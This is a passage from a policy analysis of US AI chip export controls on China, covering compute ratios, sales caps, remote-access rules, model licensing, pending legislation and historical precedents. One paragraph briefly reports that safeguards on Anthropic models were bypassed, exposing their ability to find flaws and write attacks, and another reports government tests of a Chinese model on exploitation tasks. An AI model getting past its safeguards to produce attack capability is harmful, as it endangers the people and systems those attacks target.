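The actual rule allows China less than this because it applies to each product separately. American companies also buy newer chips, such as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, that China can't get under the policy. Let *e* be the share of new American compute that comes from products eligible for sale to China. China can then add at most *e*/2 units for each unit the United States adds, and the ratio approaches 2/*e*. If *e* is 20%, China adds 0.2 units while the United States adds 2, and the ratio stays at 10. If *e* is 50%, the ratio falls to 8 after one round and approaches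 4 over later rounds. Approving Blackwell chips under the same cap would raise *e* and bring the ratios close to those in the table. These figures leave out China's own production, smuggling and rented chips, which would lower the ratio further.

Past sales also loosen the cap. The rule compares total shipments, so the H200s that American companies have already bought raise the number that can be sold to China. Phillips-Robins and Tan estimate that the cap could allow sales of as many as 2 million chips, and Chinese companies had reportedly ordered more than that by April 2026.

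The United States has compute equivalent to about 14.4 million H100s, based on ChinaTalk's world total and Epoch AI's figure for the American share. If the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 10, China has the equivalent of 1.44 million. The H200 has the same processing power as the H100, so 2 million H200s would raise China's total to 3.44 million and cut the ratio to 4.2, if the American stock stayed the same.

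The cap would be reasonable to someone who expects smooth returns and a low best ratio, such as the ratio of 2 in the earlier example where organisations took ten years to adopt AI. The cap would be hard to defend to someone who expects a race threshold, because a ratio of 2 gives a lead of less than four months even at tenfold growth.

### Proposals for a target ratio

Phillips-Robins and Tan accept that the administration wants to sell chips. They propose managing exports to keep the ratio of American to Chinese compute at perhaps 8 or 9 to 1, slightly below their estimate of the current ratio, which is between 9 and 12 to 1. Moolenaar's August letter proposes a stricter limit, holding China's compute to 10% of the American total. As Phillips-Robins and Tan describe his approach, the government would stop approving exports whenever the ratio fell below 10 to 1 and resume when it recovered.

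A target ratio suits both the smooth model, in which the best policy is a particular ratio, and a threshold that nobody can locate. Better software weakens a fixed hardware limit but leaves the ratio unchanged as long as both countries use the software.

The numbers are based on present conditions. Phillips-Robins and Tan start from the current ratio and go a little lower, and neither they nor Moolenaar derives a target from the value of a lead or the cost of keeping it. The choice between 8.5 and 10 matters less than the debate suggests, because it changes the lag by only two to four weeks at growth rates between 50-fold and tenfold a year.

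Measurement is the bigger problem. Estimates of the American share of world compute are similar, at 72% from Epoch AI and roughly 75% from a December letter by the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), but estimates for China disagree. The next table assumes the United States has the equivalent of 14.4 million H100s and shows how many H200s it could sell under each target.

| Estimate of the current ratio | China's compute (million H100s) | H200s allowed at 8.5 to 1 | H200s allowed at 10 to 1 |
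|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (top of Phillips-Robins and Tan's range) | 1.20 | 490,000 | 240,000 |
| 10 | 1.44 | 250,000 | None |
| 9 (bottom of their range) | 1.60 | 90,000 | None |
| 7.2 (Epoch AI's national shares) | 2.00 | None | None |
| 5.1 (ChinaTalk's estimate of China's supply) | 2.80 | None | None |

Phillips-Robins and Tan concede most of this. Analysts would have to estimate how many chips China has, how many its factories can make, how many it imports legally, how many smugglers bring in and how long chips last. The administration thought Huawei could make 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, but the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated about 800,000. Moolenaar suggests that the intelligence agencies produce a yearly estimate, but Phillips-Robins and Tan doubt that the agencies are set up for this kind of commercial research. An error in a yearly estimate would affect a year of orders, and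 the chips would keep running long after anyone corrected the error. DeepSeek, for example, probably trained its 2025 models partly on chips imported before the 2023 rules.

The result depends on which chips officials count, as well as how accurately they count them. Moolenaar's letter defines China's total as its own production plus the chips sold to it, which seems to leave out smuggled and rented chips. If smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, as Epoch AI estimates, leaving them out would raise the calculated ratio from 7.2 to 10.8, and officials would allow sales that the rule is meant to stop.

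Phillips-Robins and Tan recommend deciding in advance which way to err. Officials should pick a conservative ratio if letting too many chips through is the greater danger, and a more generous one if lost American sales are worse. This is sensible, but the target would then mostly reflect a judgement about the two risks. An all-or-nothing cutoff at exactly 10 to 1 implies more precision than the estimates have. A rule that reduced the allowance gradually as the estimated ratio fell would make each error less harmful.

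### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule on rented chips took effect on 19 November 2026 and applies to data centres anywhere in the world. Its limit of 12,000,000 TPP applies to all of a data centre's Chinese-headquartered customers combined, and BIS treats facilities that share workloads as one data centre. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes BIS as wanting to hinder the use of American "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors to train advanced SI models".

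The limit is low, at about 760 H100s. Running at 40% of their theoretical speed, these would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations in 100 days. The Diffusion Framework's control on models began at 10²⁶ operations, almost 40 times as many. But the limit is fixed, so better software will weaken it. If software improves tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's best guess, a data centre at the limit could match a 10²⁶-operation training run of 2026 within about 19 months.

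Because the rule applies to each data centre separately, it does more to limit one large training run than many small rentals. A hundred unconnected data centres at the limit could together rent Chinese companies the equivalent of 76,000 H100s. Those chips would be hard to use for training a single model but would work well for running AI agents. The rule therefore suits someone who worries about a threshold that one large project could reach. It doesn't cap the total computing power Chinese companies can rent, which matters in the smooth model.

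BIS also added licence requirements for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where Lutnick sees a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the transaction. *AI chip export restrictions target China's access to U.S. technology* (Tang, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, a company based in Singapore, is suspected of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China.

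Enforcement depends on what suppliers know about their customers' customers. The rule also applies if a data centre switches to serving Chinese companies after the first sale. A company can still evade the rule by hiding its Chinese ownership, though BIS expects suppliers to investigate direct and indirect owners.

The November and January rules are somewhat inconsistent. A Chinese company may be able to buy thousands of H200s for a data centre in China, but a supplier must now seek a licence to rent it the same number abroad. Renting is easier to reverse, because a cloud company can cut off a customer, whereas chips already in China are hard to recall. Moolenaar made a similar point in his August letter, which called for the same quality limit on rented chips as on sold ones and for American cloud companies to check their customers, log jobs and block attempts to train frontier models.

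### Licences for models instead of chips

In a letter of 12 June 2026, the government tried to control a capability directly by requiring licences for foreign users of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites reports that someone had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing their ability to discover unknown software flaws and write working attacks. Anthropic could not quickly identify foreign users, especially those working legally in the United States, so it switched the models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted certain trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for the more specialised model. The more widely used model became available abroad again on 1 July, with tighter safeguards.

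The Diffusion Framework's unenforced control on models used training compute as a stand-in for danger, and BIS removed that control from the regulations in November. The June letter was a response to what an AI model could do, and is the closest American export policy has come to the threshold model. But the government published no criteria, so nobody outside it knows what level of ability would trigger another letter.

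A control of this kind makes sense for an absolute threshold, but it works only until rivals build their own models, which may happen soon. On 16 July, five weeks after the first letter, the Chinese developer Moonshot released Kimi K3 and promised to publish its weights. British and American government testers tried it on 41 tasks that required exploiting flaws in a widely used piece of browser software. Kimi K3 never ran arbitrary code on the target, while the most capable closed models averaged about 20 successes. But on a simulated company network, it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

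The closed models were clearly ahead, so restricting them would have denied China some capabilities. But Kimi K3 could already sometimes carry out a complete attack on a weakly defended network, and American export controls can't remove that capability. Controls on American models also slow the training of Chinese models only by preventing distillation.

The letter initially had no exemption for allies, and the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight. The letter may not be an isolated case, since other leading developers have reportedly accepted government approval of customers for their most advanced systems.

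Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) favours controlling access to models as well as chips. It argues that better algorithms have made hardware an unreliable chokepoint, and proposes that governments restrict which queries users can run on powerful models and at what scale, and check who reaches them through the cloud. The argument about algorithms is strong against fixed hardware limits but weaker against a target ratio, since American companies can use better algorithms too. Controlling model access is still useful because chip controls can't stop a Chinese company from learning from an American model's answers.

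### What China has received

Deliveries under the January rule have been small. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report from 18 November, says Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October and has since stopped shipping them. Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, did not explain the halt or say whether it was permanent. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, and several large internet companies had received about 10,000 H200s each.

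These figures are roughly consistent. At an assumed $30,000 a chip, $2.4 billion would buy 80,000 chips, or 10,000 for each of eight companies. That would add about 3% to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's supply, so the ratio would barely change.

A much larger stock, about 600,000 H200s, was in storage in Hong Kong in early November because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, hoping to reduce its dependence on American technology. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so these chips already count as exports to China. If Beijing let them in, they would add about a fifth to ChinaTalk's figure. They also exceed the number allowed under both target ratios on every estimate in the table above, although that number would grow as American companies added compute.

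### What Congress may fix in law

Congress is close to tightening the rules. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that lawmakers moved in July 2026 to put three export control measures into the annual defence bill. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval the measures needed to join the bill. As of 4 December, Congress had not released or passed the final text.

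The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It also covers remote access, as does the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January. The ban is a fixed hardware limit with an expiry date. If it lapsed in mid-2028, Blackwell would be about four years old, and selling it then would resemble the policy of keeping exports a set number of months behind the newest chips. The ban would not cover the H200, which is a generation older than Blackwell.

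The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips shipped abroad. This would help catch smugglers and provide some of the data needed for a target ratio, but not data on Huawei's production or on chips already in China.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking tools from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron. It would give allied governments 150 days to align their controls, and companies would need American permission to service restricted tools in China. By slowing China's chipmakers, it would slow the rise of any export limit pegged to their best chip.

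The White House may act first. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) reports that Kevin Hassett, the White House's chief economic adviser, said in late November that the administration would tighten controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China. He also said that sales of the next generation of chips would face more rigorous procedures. As Faisal describes them, none of the three measures in the defence bill would set a compute ratio.

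## When do tight controls cost more than the lead they buy?

Tight controls do more harm than good if they speed up Chinese chipmaking so much that the United States loses its lead before it has made use of it. Projections by Rhodium Group suggest this is unlikely by 2030. Even if strict controls caused all the extra growth in Chinese production, the US lead would be larger than under looser controls before 2030 and the same in 2030. The losses would come in the 2030s, so they matter most to people who expect smooth returns or a distant threshold. Controls that are strict on paper but easy to evade are harder to defend, because they alarm Beijing without denying it much compute.

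### Why strict controls might backfire

Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia order from Huawei instead. This gives Huawei money to invest and customers whose engineers learn to write software for its chips. Nvidia loses the sales, and the United States can't cut those companies off later because they no longer depend on American hardware. Strict controls would then raise the compute ratio at first but lower it later, because they would make China's own supply grow faster.

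Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, is the best-known advocate of this view and has an obvious commercial interest in it. His allies include David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump. ChinaTechNews' *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026) reports that Nvidia's board dismissed Huang in November and reinstated him 11 days later. He then told Congress that Nvidia had broken no trade laws, although $10 billion of its restricted chips had reached Chinese companies and the Chinese military.

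Some people who don't sell chips agree with him. The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* accepts that the controls gained time but argues that they also promoted Chinese self-reliance. Hale (2026), in *US export controls actually helped China iron out tech supply chain 'chokepoints'*, describes a report that reached a similar conclusion.

Huang's account of China's progress weakens his argument that selling chips to China keeps it dependent. Sales can do that for long only if China's own chips are far behind, but Blablová and Rahman, in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, quote him as saying that China is "right behind us". If he is right, China will soon be able to do without Nvidia whatever Washington decides.

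The usual reply is that China wants its own chips anyway and lacks the equipment to make enough of them. American Compass' *Protecting American AI Dominance from China's Globalization Playbook* says that China already has the motive to close the gap, while the United States and allies such as Japan and the Netherlands have a decisive advantage in chipmaking equipment. IFP likewise expects H200 sales to add to China's compute but do little to slow its move to domestic chips.

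Beijing's refusal to let in the H200s stored in Hong Kong supports this reply. But China may be so cautious partly because of the controls that began in 2022. If so, Huang's objection was a good reason not to impose the controls, but it is a weaker reason to lift them now, since Beijing would expect the next administration to restore them.

### What Chinese companies did after the controls of 2007

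The best evidence that controls spur innovation comes from *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which studied the American "China Rule" of June 2007. The rule required a licence for certain goods if the exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The draft covered 77 product categories, but BIS removed 18 after reviewing their military uses, how much the United States exported, and whether China could buy them elsewhere.

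The researchers followed Chinese companies from 2001 to 2013 and compared those that had imported controlled products before the rule with those that had imported only products in the 18 categories BIS removed. They also accounted for lasting differences between companies and for economic conditions in each county each year.

| Outcome after 2007 | Change relative to the comparison group |
|---|---|
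| Imports of controlled products from the United States | −89.5% |
| Imports of controlled products from all countries | −55.4% |
| Research and development spending | +49.1% |
| All patent applications | +41.3% |
| Patent applications related to controlled products | +65.1% |
| Related patent applications by Chinese suppliers of those products | +361% |

Other foreign suppliers replaced only part of the lost imports, and the affected companies did more research of their own. This effect grew over time and was concentrated in companies not owned by the state. Domestic suppliers' patenting rose sharply in the controlled technologies but not significantly in others. Their response matters most for the chip debate because they are the counterparts of Huawei and China's toolmakers.

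This is good evidence that controls cause innovation, but it doesn't measure how many more goods China made or their quality. The 361% increase also started from a low base. The chance that a supplier applied for any related patent in a given year rose by only 4.4 percentage points. In 2007 many Chinese companies were content to rely on imports, but by 2022 a domestic chip industry was already a national priority, so new controls probably added less motivation.

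### How many chips can China make?

Huawei's production is growing from a small base. The Commerce Department estimated that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips in 2025, which CEPA, a Washington think tank, calls a fraction of domestic demand. Huawei aimed to make 600,000 of its best model, the Ascend 910C, in 2026. Each has about three quarters of the processing power of an Nvidia H100, so together they would equal about 450,000 H100s. That would add a sixth to ChinaTalk's estimate of China's supply but equal only 3% of the American total.

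If Huawei was already short of chips to sell, blocking Nvidia would not have let it sell many more in the same year. The extra orders would help it later if it used the money to build factories, but those factories need machines that the United States and its allies also restrict.

The case for expecting strong growth rests on China's largest chipmaker, SMIC. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would rise from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. (A wafer is the silicon disc from which a factory cuts chips.) In the report's baseline forecast, Ascend production uses at most 20,000 wafers a month. If SMIC gave all its advanced capacity to Ascend, it could make tens of millions of Ascend processor dies a year. Huawei is also building its own factories, and the export controls don't cover all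 of them.

But each finished chip needs high-bandwidth memory as well as processor dies. Epoch AI's low forecast for Huawei assumes that the company can't get that memory from abroad. How much China's chip production grows therefore depends a lot on how fast its own memory makers improve and whether American and allied controls on memory and tools hold.

Chip quality is another obstacle. David Feith testified to Congress in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's newest chip at the time, the Ascend 950PR, still trailed Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Blablová and Rahman, by contrast, find that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on a range of measures, though they note that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia.

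A ban on Nvidia's chips therefore gives Chinese companies more reason to invest in making their own, while a ban on tools and memory makes that investment less productive. Huang's objection is strongest against a policy that stops chip sales but lets China keep buying the equipment to make replacements.

### What the Cold War controls achieved

From 1949 to 1994, the United States worked with Japan and most of its NATO allies through a committee called CoCom to limit sales of military and dual-use technology to the Soviet bloc. In *Hard Then, Harder Now*, the political scientists Jennifer Lind and Michael Mastanduno draw mostly discouraging lessons from CoCom for the controls on China.

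During the Cold War, the list of controlled items kept growing, which made it harder to enforce and gave allies more reason to cheat. It grew partly because the emphasis shifted in the 1970s from products to the knowledge needed to make them. A 1976 report commissioned by the Pentagon even recommended controlling computers meant for ordinary commercial use, on the grounds that they would prepare Soviet society to develop advanced technology. The Soviet Union still got much of what it wanted through smuggling, spying and purchases via other countries. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had much quieter propellers, and an investigation found that a Japanese company and a Norwegian one had sold the Soviets the milling machines used to make them. The American response damaged relations with both allies.

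Estimates of CoCom's benefit are rough. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, said in 1978 that the controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics. He was judging his own programme, and the CIA soon revealed that weak enforcement had let the Soviets catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. Lind and Mastanduno think the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy couldn't absorb or spread the technology it obtained. China's economy can absorb and spread technology, as the companies in the 2007 study did, so similar controls should hold China back less.

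The comparison is more informative about a long contest than a short one. Controls that weaken over decades could still be worthwhile if AI reached a decisive threshold within three years. But at tenfold annual growth, a two-year lead in AI would require a compute ratio of 100, so we can't expect the chip controls to match Mountain's estimate.

### Rhodium Group's two scenarios

Rhodium Group estimated how two policies would change the compute ratio, which is the compute installed in the United States divided by all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent. In the looser scenario, President Trump makes deals with Beijing, and Chinese companies rent American chips through large American cloud companies. In the strict scenario, the United States enforces its controls on rentals and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Each scenario has a version with weak growth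 in China's chip production and one with strong growth.

The table converts the ratios to months with the time-lag formula.

| Policy and year | Chinese production | Compute ratio | Lead at 10-fold annual growth | Lead at 50-fold annual growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looser, 2027 | Either | 7 | 10.1 months | 6.0 months |
| Looser, 2030 | Weak | 5 | 8.4 months | 4.9 months |
| Looser, 2030 | Strong | 3 | 5.7 months | 3.4 months |
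| Strict, 2027 | Either | 12 | 13.0 months | 7.6 months |
| Strict, 2030 | Weak | 17 | 14.8 months | 8.7 months |
| Strict, 2030 | Strong | 5 | 8.4 months | 4.9 months |

The conversion agrees fairly well with one recent estimate. In the Hoover Institution's *America and China*, published in November 2026, the China analyst Dan Wang estimates that the United States has about seven times China's compute and a lead of six to nine months. For that compute ratio, the formula gives a lead of six to ten months.

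If China's production doesn't depend on American policy, strict controls are clearly better for the US lead. In 2030 they add 6.4 months at tenfold growth if Chinese production is weak, and 2.7 months if it is strong. Huang's objection therefore holds only if strict controls cause the strong production. The comparison most favourable to him is between strict controls with strong Chinese production and looser controls with weak production. Both end at a ratio of 5, so by 2030 strict controls would have gained only the earlier lead, which in 2027 was 2.8 months longer at tenfold growth and 1.7 months longer at 50-fold.

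Judging by the ratios, Rhodium's figures seem to leave this link out. Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute in 2030 under either policy. Without strong production, Chinese firms then have 20 units under looser controls and 6 under strict ones. With strong production, they have 33 and 20. Strong production therefore adds 13 or 14 units, so its effect appears to be about the same size whichever policy Washington chooses. Looser controls also add 13 or 14 units, through purchases and rentals.

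Strict controls would leave the United States with a smaller lead in 2030 only if they caused more extra production than the whole difference between Rhodium's weak and strong cases. The study of the 2007 rule gives little reason to expect that large an increase. If China made all of its 6 units itself, and strict controls raised that output by 49%, as much as the 2007 rule raised research spending, the ratio would fall from 17 to about 11. To bring the ratio down to 5, output would have to rise by 240%, to 3.4 times its original level. Research spending is a poor guide to output, but 49% is so far below 240% that it could be a large underestimate without changing the conclusion.

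Strict controls still do better if they merely make strong growth more likely. If they raise its probability from 25% to 75%, the average lead in 2030 at tenfold growth is 10.0 months under strict controls and 7.7 months under looser ones.

After 2030, strict controls could leave the United States with a smaller lead than looser ones would. In the comparison that favours Huang, the ratio falls from 12 to 5 between 2027 and 2030 under strict controls, and from 7 to 5 under looser ones. If those rates continued, the ratio in 2033 would be 2.1 after strict controls and 3.6 after looser ones. At tenfold growth, strict controls would then have reduced the US lead by 2.8 months, as much as they had added in 2027. Extending a trend from two points is crude, but a Chinese industry that had grown that fast would probably keep growing after 2030.

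Rhodium Group thinks the most likely result is a muddle between the two scenarios, in which Trump fears Chinese retaliation and his advisers keep changing his mind, while Beijing continues towards self-reliance. That may be the worst outcome for the United States, because repeated threats of tighter rules would keep Chinese companies investing in alternatives, while weak enforcement would let them keep using American chips.

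Enforcement has been weak so far. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports data showing that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts ended up in China. At an assumed 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that is enough power for about a million H100s. Chinese companies also got up to a quarter of their computing power by legally renting Nvidia chips in other countries, especially Malaysia, according to the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Political Wire's *New Rule Just Gave America the Edge Over China in AI* (2026). Losing a quarter of China's compute would raise a US-to-China compute ratio from 6 to 8. Most of the further rise to 12 in the strict scenario would have to come from stopping smuggling and H200 sales while American companies kept building.

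### How much are the lost sales worth?

The 2 million H200s that the January 2026 rule might allow would bring Nvidia $60 billion in sales at $30,000 each, and the US government would collect a quarter of that. If these sales cut the ratio from 10 to 4.2, the lead would shrink by 4.5 months at tenfold growth, so Nvidia would sell about $13 billion in chips for each month of lead lost. At 50-fold growth, it would sell about $23 billion for each month lost.

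In the smooth model, officials can compare that sum with the value of the lead. In the earlier example, where the benefit of a lead was $100 billion × ln(*R*) a year, the same fall in the ratio would cost $87 billion a year, so selling would be the worse choice if the loss lasted even one year. If slow adoption made the lead worth a fifth as much, the loss would be $17 billion a year, and selling would be the better choice unless it lasted more than about three and a half years.

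The $60 billion also overstates what the United States gives up by refusing to sell. IFP points out that the H200 uses the same generation of TSMC's manufacturing process as the newer Blackwell chips. As long as Nvidia can't meet demand, some of the capacity freed by not supplying China can be used to make chips for American buyers, which also adds to the US side of the ratio. The loss would be larger if demand elsewhere weakened and Nvidia had spare capacity.

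Selling China more powerful chips would bring in more revenue but shrink the US lead further. IFP earlier estimated that in 2026 the United States would gain 31 times as much new AI compute as China if it banned all exports and stopped smuggling, but less than four times as much if it approved the B30A, a Blackwell chip for the Chinese market.

### When should the United States use its leverage?

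The International Center for Law & Economics says the dispute over controls is mainly about timelines, and the arithmetic supports this. Someone who fully accepts Huang's objection should still favour strict controls if the threshold is likely to come before 2030, because the United States would have a bigger lead when it arrived, but should favour looser controls if the threshold is more likely to come after 2030. Someone who thinks controls cause little extra production can support them in either case.

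If the race threshold is a 12-month lead, then at tenfold annual growth the ratio of computing power must reach 10. Strict controls reach that ratio in 2027, but looser controls never do. If a six-month lead is enough, the ratio only has to reach 3.2, and looser controls achieve this except in 2030 with strong Chinese production. In that case, strict controls would reduce chip sales for several years without changing the result.

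Parrack adds that the value of the compute ratio depends on timing. As AI improves, more of the work of AI research shifts from people to chips, so a compute advantage speeds up research more. A ratio of 12 just before AI can do most of that research would be worth more than the same ratio in 2023. This favours strict controls now if that point is a year or two away, and preserving the ability to impose them later if it is ten years away.

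In the smooth model, a month of lead in 2035 is worth as much as a month in 2027, apart from any discount for later years. A policy that gains 2.8 months of lead for a while and later loses as much is therefore not worth the sales it costs. Harithas warns in his CSIS paper against short-term thinking while no one knows when advanced AI will arrive. His warning is sound, but it doesn't support loose controls on chipmaking tools, which last longer than chips.

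### Did the controls of 2022 come too early?

If controls weaken as the target adapts, the best time to impose them may be shortly before AI reaches a decisive threshold. On this view, the United States revealed its leverage in October 2022, years before the lead could have been decisive, and gave China time to prepare.

The criticism is fairly strong for chips. According to IFP, developers have used each past generation of AI chips to train leading models for roughly four years. A chip that the United States kept from China in late 2022 would therefore have mattered little to a race in 2027. The trade-off was especially bad in the rule's first year, because the rule warned Beijing while the A800 and H800 were still on sale.

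The case for delaying controls is much weaker for chipmaking tools, which stay useful for longer. The milling machines sold to the Soviet Union similarly let it keep making quiet propellers after the sale. If the 2022 controls were meant to limit China's supply at a later threshold, they arguably came late for tools.

Starting early also gave the government practice. Closing the main loopholes took four years, and smuggling is still a problem. A government that issued its first rule a year before the threshold would probably find similar gaps and not have time to close them.

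### Could Washington wait until a threshold is close?

Waiting to stop chip sales has an advantage that critics tend to miss, because American compute is growing so fast that old chips soon make up a small share of the total. Suppose Washington allows unrestricted sales until the ratio of American to Chinese compute is 3, then stops them all. If American compute grows 2.5-fold a year and China's stays the same, the ratio reaches 12 in about 18 months.

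Those assumptions are generous. If China's compute still grew by half each year, through its own factories and smuggling, the same recovery would take nearly three years. A Chinese government that expected a cutoff could also stockpile chips beforehand, and each doubling of its stock would add nine months to the recovery at the faster rate. It would also keep building factories to avoid depending on a supplier that planned to cut it off at the decisive moment.

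Officials would therefore need at least 18 months' warning. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, they would have to recognise the threshold when American developers had only about a thirtieth of what they needed to reach it. They would need even more warning if Congress or allied governments had to act first. If AI began to speed up its own development, effective compute would grow faster and officials would have less warning.

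Renting chips to China avoids much of this problem, because a renter can't stockpile computing power for later. Chinese companies could still use rented chips to catch up in the meantime, and they would keep any models they had already trained. But for someone who thinks a threshold is distant and wants to keep China dependent until it is near, renting makes more sense than selling.
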